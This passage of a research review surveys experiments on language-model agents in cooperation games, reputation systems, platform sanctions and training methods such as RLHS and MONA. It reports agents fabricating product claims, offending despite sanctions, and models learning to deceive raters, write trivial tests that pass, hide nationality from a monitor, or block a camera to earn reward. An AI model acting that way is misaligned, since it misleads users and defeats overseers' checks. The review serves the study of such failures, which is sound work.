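| Reputation, fuller history | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
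| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 69 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

Mediators and contracts did best, but neither depends on later feedback, and contracts change the payoffs. Repetition and reputation both depend on later rounds, and reputation achieved only about half as much. In the traveller's dilemma, reputation did no better than having no mechanism.

Theory did not predict this gap. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, but so can everyone defecting. For the mechanisms that depend on future rounds, cooperation is an equilibrium only if the chance of another round is high enough.

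### What the agents did with the record

Tewolde and colleagues found lower average payoffs with the fuller history in all four games, although the gap was large only in the trust game. In theory, a fuller history should help, because it can show whether a past defection was a justified punishment. When they varied the history length and the chance of continuing in the prisoner's dilemma, the fuller history did better in two of the five settings, so it's safer to conclude that it didn't help than that it did harm.

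The format of the history may be part of the reason. The prompt gave it as a raw log of moves and points, with each earlier partner's history nested inside the entry for that encounter, so an agent had to work out for itself which defections were justified.

The agents did respond to bad records, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history.

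Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the reasons agents gave for their choices. Under reputation, 58 per cent of explanations mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies, a much higher rate than under the other mechanisms. Agents occasionally mentioned reciprocity under repetition but not under reputation. These reasons are consistent with how the agents behaved, though a model's written reasons may not be what caused its choice.

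With the simpler record, average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 1.54 to 1.41 to 1.32 as the stated chance of another round rose from 70 to 80 to 90 per cent, even though a higher chance should in theory make cooperation more attractive. Tewolde and colleagues weighted each round by the probability of reaching it, so the first three rounds make up about two-thirds of the average at 70 per cent but only about 30 per cent at 90. If cooperation started high and then declined, the averages would fall in this way even if the agents behaved identically in all three settings.

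### When better-paid models spread

Tewolde and colleagues then calculated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned more. They started with equal shares of the six models and applied a rule called replicator dynamics 1,000 times. At each step, the rule multiplies a model's share by e^(0.1 × its average payoff against the current mix), then rescales the shares so they add up to one. If one model's average payoff is half a point higher than another's, the ratio of their shares doubles about every 14 steps. The models don't change, and the calculation reuses the payoffs from games they already played. This process resembles the slow loop in which owners replace one merchant agent with another.

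Without any mechanism, this selection reduced the average from 7 to 2 on the same scale. It raised the average from 59 to 99 with repetition and brought it to almost exactly 100 with mediation or contracts.

A simplified population shows why the direction changes. Suppose some agents start by cooperating and then copy their partner's last move, while the rest always defect. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above and an 80 per cent chance of another round, their average payoffs per round are:

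| | Against a copier | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Copier | 2 | 0.8 |
| Defector | 1.4 | 1 |

Copiers earn more than defectors if they make up over 25 per cent of the population. Their share then grows, which increases their advantage, until everyone cooperates. Below 25 per cent, defectors take over. In a single round, a cooperator always earns 1 point less than a defector facing the same population, so selection eliminates cooperation from any mixed starting point. The rise in cooperation under repetition therefore depended partly on how many of the six models already cooperated with partners that cooperated back.

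Tewolde and colleagues couldn't run this calculation for reputation, because each agent plays against a changing group and there is no table of payoffs for each pair of models to reuse. Selection might even have reduced cooperation if owners copied the best earner. In the public goods game with the simpler record, Qwen3-30B earned 1.22 points per round and the two Gemini versions about 1.01, barely more than the 1 point that everyone gets if nobody contributes. In the first round, the Gemini versions were more willing to contribute than the other models, which kept their points at least half the time.

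An early lead doesn't always last, though. In one example with contracts, Qwen3-30B started as the second-best earner in the same game but finished second-worst as the models it had profited from became rarer. To find out what selection does under reputation, researchers would have to run new games with different mixes of models.

### Gossip that includes a judgement

Agents cooperated much more in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), even though their prompts also described them as self-interested and they couldn't choose their partners. In the main experiment, nine agents running on the same model played a donation game. In each round, one agent could pay 1 so that another received 5, and no pair met twice. The prompt gave a discount factor of 0.99.

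After each choice, the recipient published a short message about the donor that everyone could read. It also chose the message's tone: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. In the comparison condition, nobody published anything, so a donor's later partners knew nothing about its behaviour. The table shows how often donors gave.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, with a known last round |
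|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |

Gossip raised cooperation for every model, but for six of the eight, the effect almost disappeared when the prompt stated which round would be the last. All the games lasted 36 rounds, so the difference came from what the agents expected. Agents that reason backwards from a known last round have no reason to protect a reputation, and most of these models behaved accordingly. GPT-4o mini kept giving even when told the last round, which suggests that much of its cooperation was not a response to incentives.

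The results varied more in a second game, a prisoner's dilemma in which both players could pay 1 to give the other 5. With gossip and no known last round, DeepSeek's reasoning mode still cooperated every time, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cooperated only 23 per cent of the time and Llama 4 Maverick 17 per cent.

The games were also very short. Only one agent could donate per round, so each of the nine made only four donation decisions. The high rates show that the agents anticipated the value of a good reputation, but they don't show whether the agents would still cooperate after hundreds of rounds and a few undeserved complaints.

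Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of the gossip's format by replacing each written message with a single digit, 0 or 1. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had no shared convention about what the digits meant. Even when the prompt explained that 1 was positive and 0 negative, several models cooperated less than they had with written messages. The payoffs and timing were the same, so this is the clearest evidence in these studies that the format of reputational information affects agents' behaviour.

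### Choosing partners by reputation

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025), reputations also influence who meets whom. Each agent in the system, RepuNet, writes a short assessment of every partner, with a score from −1 to 1, and updates it after each encounter. The agent then decides whether to stay connected to that partner. It can also gossip to another agent, which judges how credible the gossip is before updating its own assessment.

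Ren and colleagues tested 20 agents based on GPT-4o mini in three situations. The first was a prisoner's dilemma that paid 3 each for joint cooperation, 1 each for joint defection and 5 to a lone defector. In the second, residents decided whether to join an energy-saving programme. In the third, one agent invested money with another, which could keep more of the proceeds than it had promised. The table shows cooperation, participation and successful investment over the last five rounds.

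| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Most of the improvement came from agents' written assessments of each other. The assessments alone raised the rates by 62 to 81 percentage points, compared with 9 to 37 points for gossip alone. Once agents had the assessments, gossip added only 2 to 4 points. RepuNet's overall effect in the prisoner's dilemma was similar with two other models, raising cooperation from 10 to 95 per cent with Qwen3 Plus and from 25 to 95 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

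Ren and colleagues ended each experiment once cooperation had stabilised, so their figures are closer to long-run behaviour than those of Zhu and colleagues, whose agents made four decisions each. However, Ren and colleagues described half of the agents as altruistic in the prompts. This can't explain the difference between the conditions, since the same altruists were present when only 9 per cent of choices were cooperative. It also can't fully explain the 93 per cent cooperation rate with RepuNet. If both types of agent played equally often and the altruists always cooperated, the self-interested agents must still have cooperated 86 per cent of the time.

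The wording of the prompts is a bigger concern, because agents had to rate each other and themselves on trustworthiness, willingness to help and cooperate, and competence. Being asked to rate its own willingness to cooperate could make a model cooperate more, even if no other agent used the rating. To test this, a control group could write the same assessments without anyone seeing or acting on them.

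The results also don't show how much partner choice contributed, because none of the four conditions kept the reputations while assigning partners at random. Agents with good reputations formed tight clusters and cut off those with bad ones, which would penalize defection.

### Why the results disagree

| | Tewolde and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about a partner | Raw log of moves and points | Public messages with a judgement | The agent's own written assessment, plus gossip |
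| Partners | Random | Random, never the same pair twice | Partly chosen by reputation |
| Instructions | Maximise own points | Maximise own long-run payoff | Half self-interested, half altruistic |
| Group | Six different models | Copies of one model | Copies of one model |

Both studies used self-interested prompts and random partners, so these can't explain why Zhu and colleagues found more cooperation than Tewolde and colleagues. The format of the record is a plausible explanation. Later partners who read a message criticising a donor learn how at least one other agent interprets what happened, whereas agents with a raw log must each interpret it themselves and guess what others will conclude. The experiment with single digits supports this explanation.

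The payoffs also differed. Cooperating cost 1 in both studies but gave the partner 2 in Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma and 5 in Zhu and colleagues' games. According to Heller and Mohlin's theory, a record of what both sides did can sustain cooperation in this kind of prisoner's dilemma only if the benefit is more than twice the cost. In Tewolde and colleagues' game, the benefit is exactly twice the cost. Written judgements might therefore have helped less with a benefit of 2, and raw logs might have worked better with a benefit of 5.

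The mix of models could matter too. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few uncooperative agents may spoil interactions for everyone when partners keep changing. Under repetition, an uncooperative model such as GPT-4o affects only its one partner, but under reputation every agent may meet it, retaliate, and then carry that retaliation on its own record. When Zhu and colleagues added a single agent that always defected, the others gradually stopped giving to it.

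Partner choice, the altruistic agents and the wording of the prompts could all have contributed to the high cooperation in RepuNet, and the experiment does not separate them. Generous payoffs don't explain it, because by Heller and Mohlin's condition, RepuNet's prisoner's dilemma is even less favourable to cooperation than Tewolde and colleagues'. But Heller and Mohlin's theory assumes random partners, and RepuNet's agents could avoid defectors instead of having to punish them.

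The most useful next experiment would keep Tewolde and colleagues' models, payoffs and random partners, and replace only the raw log with written judgements.

### Late and false reputations

None of the three studies varied how out of date a reputation was. Tewolde and colleagues' records were always accurate and included the latest round. They varied how many past rounds the record covered, from two to four, but not how late it arrived. Zhu and colleagues published each message immediately. In RepuNet, gossip passes from one agent to another, so some agents presumably hear about a defection later than others, but Ren and colleagues did not control or measure this delay.

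Zhu and colleagues tested false information by adding two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more on average than these two, because they could compare the gossip with their own experience. In another test, donors could publish reports about their own behaviour. Strong reasoning models mostly stayed cooperative and honest, while some weaker ones defected and claimed to have cooperated. These tests show that gossip can remain useful despite some lying, but neither varied the share of false messages to find where cooperation breaks down.

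Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma would suit a test of delay, because theory predicts a sharp limit if other agents learn of a defection only from the record and then defect against the culprit for good. With an 80 per cent chance of another round, an agent that defects unnoticed for three rounds expects to gain 2.44 points and then lose 2.56, so cooperating is slightly better. If it goes unnoticed for four rounds, it expects to gain 2.95 and lose only 2.05. Full cooperation should therefore be possible if others can react by the fourth round, but not if they must wait until the fifth.

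Zhu and colleagues' game would need changes before it could test this. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a benefit five times the cost, donors would have reason to cooperate even if news of a defection took nearly 160 of their own turns to spread. Each agent had only eight turns. If a shorter delay reduced cooperation, the drop would come from how the models respond to delay, since giving would still be in their interest.

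## Language-model agents under sanctions and correction

In those experiments, a bad record harmed an agent only if other agents acted on it. A platform can also penalise agents directly, as in Yang and colleagues' simulated marketplace. Each merchant saw some of a product's true attributes and could add others to its listing. Under competitive pressure, 63 to 80 per cent of the added attributes were false, even though merchants were told to be honest.

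Yang and colleagues reworded the honesty instruction in several ways, including as a polite request, a strict rule, an ethical appeal and a checklist. Only a warning about complaints and penalties reduced fabrication much, and only in two of the four models. With this warning, the fabrication rate under pressure to win was 48 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini and 43 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 72 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and 81 per cent for Gemma 3 27B.

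### How the penalty works

The platform cannot check claims, so it relies on the complaint rate D:

D = (chance that a misled buyer complains) × H + (chance that a satisfied buyer complains) × (1 − H) + random noise

H stands for the harm done. It is the false share of the merchant's added attributes, scaled by how many buyers its reputation attracts. The merchant's reputation r lies between 0 and 1, and the merchant sees it as a rating of 5r stars. After each round, the platform updates it:

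new r = r + ρ(1 − r) − penalty

penalty = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

In the first formula, a damaged reputation recovers at a rate ρ. In the second, τ is a tolerance for mistaken complaints, c sets the overall strength of the penalty, and λ makes it more severe for sellers with better reputations. Yang and colleagues call this rule CARP. They include λ because they assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less. In their model, a misled buyer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with the worst reputation as about one with the best. Without λ, the most trusted sellers would therefore be penalised least for each false claim.

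Suppose two merchants both have a reputation of 0.8, or four stars. One is honest, while 60 per cent of the attributes the other adds are false. Yang and colleagues set τ to about 0.075 and λ to about 3.6, and 5 per cent of satisfied buyers complain by mistake. For illustration, suppose 20 per cent of misled buyers complain, with c = 1, ρ = 0.1, H = 0.6 for the dishonest merchant and no random noise.

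| | Honest merchant | Dishonest merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint rate | 5% | 14% |
| Excess over the tolerance | none | 6.5 points |
| Penalty | 0 | 1 × 3.88 × 0.065 = 0.25 |
| New reputation | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| New rating | 4.1 stars | 2.8 stars |

If the penalty did not rise with reputation, the dishonest merchant would still have 3.8 stars.

The tolerance protects honest sellers, who kept all their sales under CARP but only 89 per cent when Yang and colleagues removed the tolerance. It also allows some lying. In the example, a merchant could make one in six of its added claims false without ever being penalised. The language models were bad at exploiting this. When Yang and colleagues told the models about the tolerance and instructed them to stay just below it, the models fabricated 47 to 77 per cent of their additions and lost their good ratings.

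### What made the merchants change

Yang and colleagues ran 30 merchants for six rounds under four conditions to test whether the penalty changed what the merchants wrote. The prompt always said that sales depended partly on the star rating, but it did not say that false claims would lower the rating. In two conditions, the platform kept ratings high whatever the merchants did.

| Do false claims lower the rating? | Text added to the prompt | Change in fabrication |
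|---|---|---|
| No | None | Baseline |
| No | Placebo | At most 4 points |
| Yes | Placebo | Almost none beyond the placebo alone |
| Yes | Reflection note | Down by 17 to 62 points |

The reflection note, which Yang and colleagues call SPARC, appeared after a merchant's rating fell. The placebo appeared in the same rounds and was about as long, but it was only a request to review how the merchant organised and worded its listings. The table gives the results for the version that kept the text in memory. Fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

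Even without the note, the penalty protected some buyers, because merchants with low ratings sold less.

The design doesn't establish Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the merchants who received the note were acting in their own interest rather than obeying an instruction. The note said the rating fell because of "whatever you CHANGED in your last listing" and told the merchant to reverse that change. A merchant that had just added false claims would remove them by following this advice. The placebo contained no such instruction. Merchants whose ratings stayed high kept fabricating, but they never received the note either. A fifth condition could tell merchants to reverse their last change without any fall in rating. If fabrication fell just as much, the correction would have been enough without the sanction.

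In another version, every prompt included the rule that unsupported claims lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer buyers. This was less effective than the note. Under the penalty, in 27 to 69 per cent of their written explanations, the merchants blamed a fall on one of their own claims and resolved to remove it, compared with 62 to 80 per cent with the note. But they often did not change their listings enough, and fabrication stayed near 50 per cent, whereas with the note it fell to between 6 and 31 per cent.

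### An offender that carried on

Sanctions had little effect on the main offender in the experiment reported in *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026). Ten agents lived in a simulated town, where they could work, talk and vote, but also punch, intimidate or rob each other and set fire to buildings. All ten used the same Grok model, which the researchers chose because an earlier simulation with Grok had turned violent.

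Victims and witnesses could report a crime from anywhere in town. In one condition, the software randomly determined whether a report could be proved, using the rates at which police in New South Wales take legal action over similar crimes. In the other, every action left a signed record, so any accurate report led to a sanction. Each condition had five runs of two simulated days.

One agent, called Anchor, committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, the time between turns. Only eight sanctions were not followed by another crime, and seven of those came in the last two hours of a run.

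Anchor's profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict", including through "physical confrontations". According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, Anchor treated a report as more conflict, not as a penalty, in its written reasoning. So the sanction reduced something that Anchor's instructions gave it little reason to protect.

The sanctions were also too weak to deter an agent that did care about them. An agent that intimidated someone gained 80 points of Influence, which raised its pay, and lost 210 if a report against it was proven. Victims and witnesses reported about a third of these crimes. Even if all reports were proven, they would have had to report more than 38 per cent to make intimidation unprofitable. Witness evidence proved 49 per cent of intimidation reports, and at that rate they would have had to report more than 78 per cent.

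The other nine agents committed 11 crimes when proof was certain, compared with 28 when it wasn't. They received only three sanctions between them, so their own punishment can't explain much of the difference. The prompt may have mattered more, because agents read in it either that a reported crime "is always proven" or only that it might be. The pattern was similar in an earlier set of runs, in which agents had to report crimes at the police station. The other nine committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 with witness evidence and 9 with signed records. Telling agents that proof is certain may therefore deter those with little reason to offend, but a few runs dominated by one offender are too little evidence to be sure.

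Hyland-Wood and colleagues argue that blocking harmful actions is safer than punishing them. No crimes occurred when their record system refused the four criminal actions. They had an interest in this result because they designed the system, but they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

### Penalties in the agents' own currency

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that sanctions can fail even when they take away what an agent is trying to earn. The agents in the study chose memes to post on simulated discussion forums, aiming to collect "karma", a score based on upvotes. The prompt warned that offensive memes had a 30 per cent chance of removal and that removal would reduce their karma.

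Harmful memes had a lower expected payoff than harmless ones. A meme with a base score of b earned 6b in the right forum, but moderators had a 30 per cent chance of removing a harmful one, which then lost 4b. Its expected value was 0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b, half that of a harmless meme with the same base score. Harmful memes had slightly higher base scores, but the difference was far too small to make up for this. In a tournament between ten models, nine would have earned more if each harmful post had earned that model's average for funny, harmless posts. Gemma 3 27B chose harmful memes 92 per cent of the time and finished last with about 32,000 karma, having lost another 25,000 through those choices.

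Agents chose harmful memes in 63.3 per cent of rounds that followed a removal, and in 34.5 per cent of rounds that followed a round without one. Sakib and colleagues take this as evidence that removals do not deter, but the comparison pools all ten models. A model that often posts harmful memes has more of them removed, so it contributes more of the rounds after removals. If each model had kept choosing harmful memes at its own average rate, the tournament totals imply that the pooled figures would have been about 50 per cent after a removal and 45 per cent after a round without one. The mix of models seems to explain some of the gap, but not most of it. Comparing each model's choices after removals with its choices after other rounds would show whether removals made it more likely to choose harmful memes.

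A separate test raised the stated risk of removal from 30 to 50 per cent. Harmful choices rose from 30 to 36 per cent under a neutral prompt and from 40 to 43 per cent under one that threatened elimination, but both changes were within the margin of error. The models did take some account of the stated risk. When Sakib and colleagues lowered it to 20 per cent, four models under threat of elimination chose harmful memes 8 to 17 percentage points more often.

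The threat of removing low earners from the game was itself a sanction, and it raised the share of harmful choices from 30 to 39 per cent across three models, even when the rule was worded calmly. The models seem to have assumed that offensive content earns karma, so a stronger incentive to earn karma led them further towards a losing strategy.

The agents may also have found it hard to learn from their losses. The prompt did not give the size of the penalty or specify which memes counted as harmful. Sakib and colleagues' sample status panels show the agent's balance and recent wins or losses, but do not identify any post that moderators removed. If the other prompts were similar, an agent could see that it was losing karma but not which choice had caused the loss.

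### Punishment the players may not have seen

In the fourth experiment, other players imposed the sanctions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested groups of four agents in a ten-round public goods game. Each round, every agent could put up to 20 tokens in a shared pot. Each token returned 0.4 to every player, so contributing helped the group but left the contributor with fewer tokens than keeping them would have. In one version, players could then punish each other, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target.

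In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, the option to punish raised final-round contributions from 3.0 tokens to 15.2, but for six Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes it lowered them by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. The models had less free-riding to correct, because they contributed between 8 and 16 tokens in the final round even without punishment.

Three of the six models also directed more punishment at players who contributed more, which gave those players no reason to become more generous. Only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors, and its contributions fell by just half a token.

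The agents may not have known that anyone had punished them. The contribution prompts that Teo prints list past contributions and earnings but contain nothing about punishment. At most, an agent might have seen lower earnings and had to guess why. Teo's software also counted as zero any punishment decision it couldn't read. The study is a working draft about one family of small, old models, so it is weak evidence of how current models would respond to a punishment clearly described in the prompt.

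### Invisible, irrelevant or linked to the goal

These results suggest a distinction between three situations:

- The sanction is invisible to the agent. This may have been the case in Teo's game.
- The agent can see the sanction, but it has little bearing on the agent's stated goal. Anchor is the clearest example.
- The agent can see the sanction, and it reduces what the agent was told to pursue. Yang and colleagues' merchants lost sales, and Sakib and colleagues' agents lost karma.

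Only the third gives the agent both the information and a reason to change, but even that was not enough. Merchants who saw the placebo lost stars and sales but kept fabricating. They changed when a note linked the loss to something they had done and told them how to respond. Sakib and colleagues' agents got no such note. An agent also needs to work out which of its actions caused the loss, and a model doesn't reliably do this by itself.

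A language model with fixed weights can overlook a penalty because it receives the penalty only as text, whereas a penalty directly changes the number a simple reinforcement learner uses to choose its next action. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes simulations by Chica and colleagues in which Q-learning programs set prices. A penalty for charging more than the market average sharply reduced collusion, and a large enough penalty almost eliminated it.

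Some sanctions can work without a response from the agent. Idowu and colleagues distinguish penalties on an agent's score from restrictions on what it can do, such as disabling its tools or excluding it from valuable transactions. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, argues that an agent without memory may not know that it was sanctioned in the previous round. Limiting how often it can post would contain the damage even if it learned nothing. Johnson also proposes notifying the agent's operator after serious violations, so that someone who remembers them can correct the agent. This argument rests on the design alone, because Johnson's simulation never triggered the sanctions.

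### The missing test of delay

None of these experiments varies the delay between an act and its sanction. Yang and colleagues' merchants saw the effect on their rating in the next round. Hyland-Wood and colleagues imposed sanctions as soon as a report was proven, and did not control how long agents took to report a crime. In the other two experiments, the penalty came in the same round as the choice. The results don't show whether delaying a sanction would change the behaviour agents settle into.

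They do suggest one way delay could cause harm. The reflection note is an instruction to reverse the merchant's last change to its listing, which is good advice only if that change caused the rating to fall. Suppose a merchant falsely claims in round 1 that a jacket is waterproof, then correctly adds in round 4 that it has two pockets. If complaints about waterproofing lower the merchant's rating after round 4, following the note would lead it to delete the claim about pockets and keep the false one. Idowu and colleagues suggest penalising several recent steps rather than just the latest, but that would penalise the true claim along with the false one.

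Researchers could test this directly in Yang and colleagues' marketplace by delaying each rating change by one, three or ten rounds, and having the note refer either to the last change or to the specific listing that drew the complaints. The runs would need to last hundreds of rounds, because with a ten-round lag a six-round run would end before the first sanction arrived. If fabrication settled at the same level for every lag when the note named the listing, but rose with the lag when it did not, then the rise would be due to lost information about what caused the sanction, not to the delay.

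## Training experiments: judging a model's answer now, later or by forecast

The merchants in Yang and colleagues' marketplace could respond only to text in their prompts. Training can change the model itself, and developers commonly train chat models on human ratings. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the chat model's weights so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. PPO, the method that produced rigidly high prices in Frick's simulations, is one way to do this. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model on the pairs of answers.

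### Why an early rating can reward a false answer

People usually rate an answer as soon as they have read it. That is good enough if they can check it on the spot, but the value of advice depends on what happens after someone follows it. Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict the outcome, and that prediction depends partly on what the model has just told them.

Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on sale has it. If the assistant says so, the shopper leaves without buying and gives a lukewarm rating. If it falsely claims that one of them is 8K, the shopper buys it, leaves happy and gives a higher rating. Training on these ratings reinforces the false claim. Collecting more ratings would not help, because this error always favours the answer that raises false hopes, whereas raters' careless mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of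 comparisons.

### Simulated hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a remedy called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After the user acts on the assistant's advice, a language model simulates the outcome, such as whether a television they bought meets their requirement. The user rates the assistant only after seeing the simulated outcome.

Two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, were the assistants and advised simulated users on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, only the assistant could see the features of the three options. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, chose between the options, simulated the outcome and compared pairs of conversations. Each task had 10,000 of these comparisons for training.

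Liang and colleagues also measured the user's true utility. A user who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase did not meet the requirement scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of a suitable option divided by the price paid. The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training method | When users rated the assistant | Average rating | True utility |
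|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With immediate ratings, nearly all users were delighted at the time, but on average they ended up worse off than if they had bought nothing. Their average utility was −0.71, and since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71 per cent of them must have bought something unsuitable.

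Real people then tried two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. The 200 participants chose questions from a short menu, read the assistant's answers, and decided whether to buy. They rated the assistant once before learning whether their purchase met the requirement and once after.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
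| Later rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two assistants.

RLHS gives the rater information that would normally come later, without anyone having to wait for it. The assistant learned different behaviour even though users' payoffs and the timing of the training signal stayed the same. This is good evidence that what the rater knows can change the behaviour a model settles into, even when feedback isn't delayed.

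The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, PPO training still produced a positive utility of 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the assistant told the user, so the assistant gains nothing by misleading the user about the outcome. But these outcomes were easy to simulate, because they depended on comparing a purchase with a list of features. Simulating whether a change of career works out would be much harder.

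They also prove that a rater who looks only N periods ahead misses at most δ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference in value between two courses of action, where δ is the discount factor per period. With a discount factor of 0.9 per week, a rater with ten weeks of hindsight could miss up to 31 per cent of that difference, but one with fifty weeks would miss less than 1 per cent.

RLHS seems to have no independent replication. There is a little evidence that real users also revise their ratings. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate chatbot answers during everyday use and again about 44 hours later. Across 71 answers, they changed their trust rating 40 times, lowering it 32 times. Of the five qualities rated, only trust showed a statistically significant change, and only narrowly. The researchers did not train a model on the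 later ratings.

### Rewarding each step by forecast

A different method, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), keeps later outcomes out of training altogether. It targets reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by doing something its designer would not want. In multi-step reward hacking, an early action sets up a later one, and neither would earn a high reward alone. An overseer who judges each action separately may not notice the hack.

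From step i onwards, ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the usual discounted total:

rᵢ + δrᵢ₊₁ + δ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, maximises only:

rᵢ + aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how useful the action will be later. The model can still learn to take steps that help only in the long run, provided the overseer can see why they would. If a step sets up a trick that raises a later reward, the step gets no credit for that reward.

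Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The overseer checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA model got a lower reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The methods differed only in whether the reward for the code also counted towards writing the tests.

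In the second, the same kind of model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, and the monitor did not detect it. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an identical English applicant's as needing "careful consideration". When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply, but the MONA model's did not. The MONA model made decisions about as well as is possible without using nationality.

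The third was a small grid in which an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. If pushing one box takes 10 steps, the agent earns 0.9. If it takes 30 steps to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, the agent earns 1.7. Agents given ordinary training learned this trick, but agents trained with MONA did not. When the researchers tried intermediate horizons, longer ones made the trick more likely but also helped the agent complete the task when the overseer's forecasts were poor.

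In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reran the simplest version of the grid experiment and checked the original team's released results for PPO. In those results, agents given ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5 per cent of games. Agents trained with MONA never blocked it and did the intended task 99.9 per cent of the time. These figures come from the original team's data, so they are not an independent replication.

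The original grid experiment took its forecasts from a program that had the intended solution built in. Heath replaced them with forecasts learned from examples. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had at most a few thousand training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may have avoided cheating only because it had learned so little.

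### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy when the forecasts are perfect. If the forecasts assume that an expert will finish the task, the model does at least as well as that expert. But the model cannot be expected to find good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Their example is a move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it.

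MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. The programming model could still write code that listed the expected answers to its tests, and a chat model could still flatter its user. Farquhar and colleagues intended the method for models whose strategies people can no longer evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested MONA with two learning agents that bid against each other in a series of auctions. Under MONA, each agent learned from one auction at a time and bid up to its own limit. Ordinary training covered the whole series, so the agents could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. They experimented with this, and hid information about their limits in their opening bids, but ended up bidding to the limit as they had under MONA. The researchers call the result inconclusive and blame the training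 set-up. Still, the longer horizon changed the agents' incentives without changing the behaviour they settled into.

### Better information, but more time to influence the judge

RLHS and MONA support opposite conclusions about delaying judgement because waiting lets the judge learn more about what the model did but also gives the model more chances to influence the judge.

Suppose a merchant earns an extra 5 by falsely calling a jacket waterproof, and pays a fine of 12 if the buyer gives the jacket a bad rating. Each week there is a 50 per cent chance of a storm that exposes the leak. Each week the merchant also sends the buyer a message about jacket care. If the buyer still blames the jacket, the message has a 20 per cent chance of convincing them that any leak is due to bad washing. The platform can choose when to collect the rating.

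| Rating collected after | Leak exposed by then | Buyer not convinced | Chance of a bad rating | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 50% | 80% | 40% | 4.8 |
| 2 weeks | 75% | 64% | 48% | 5.8 |
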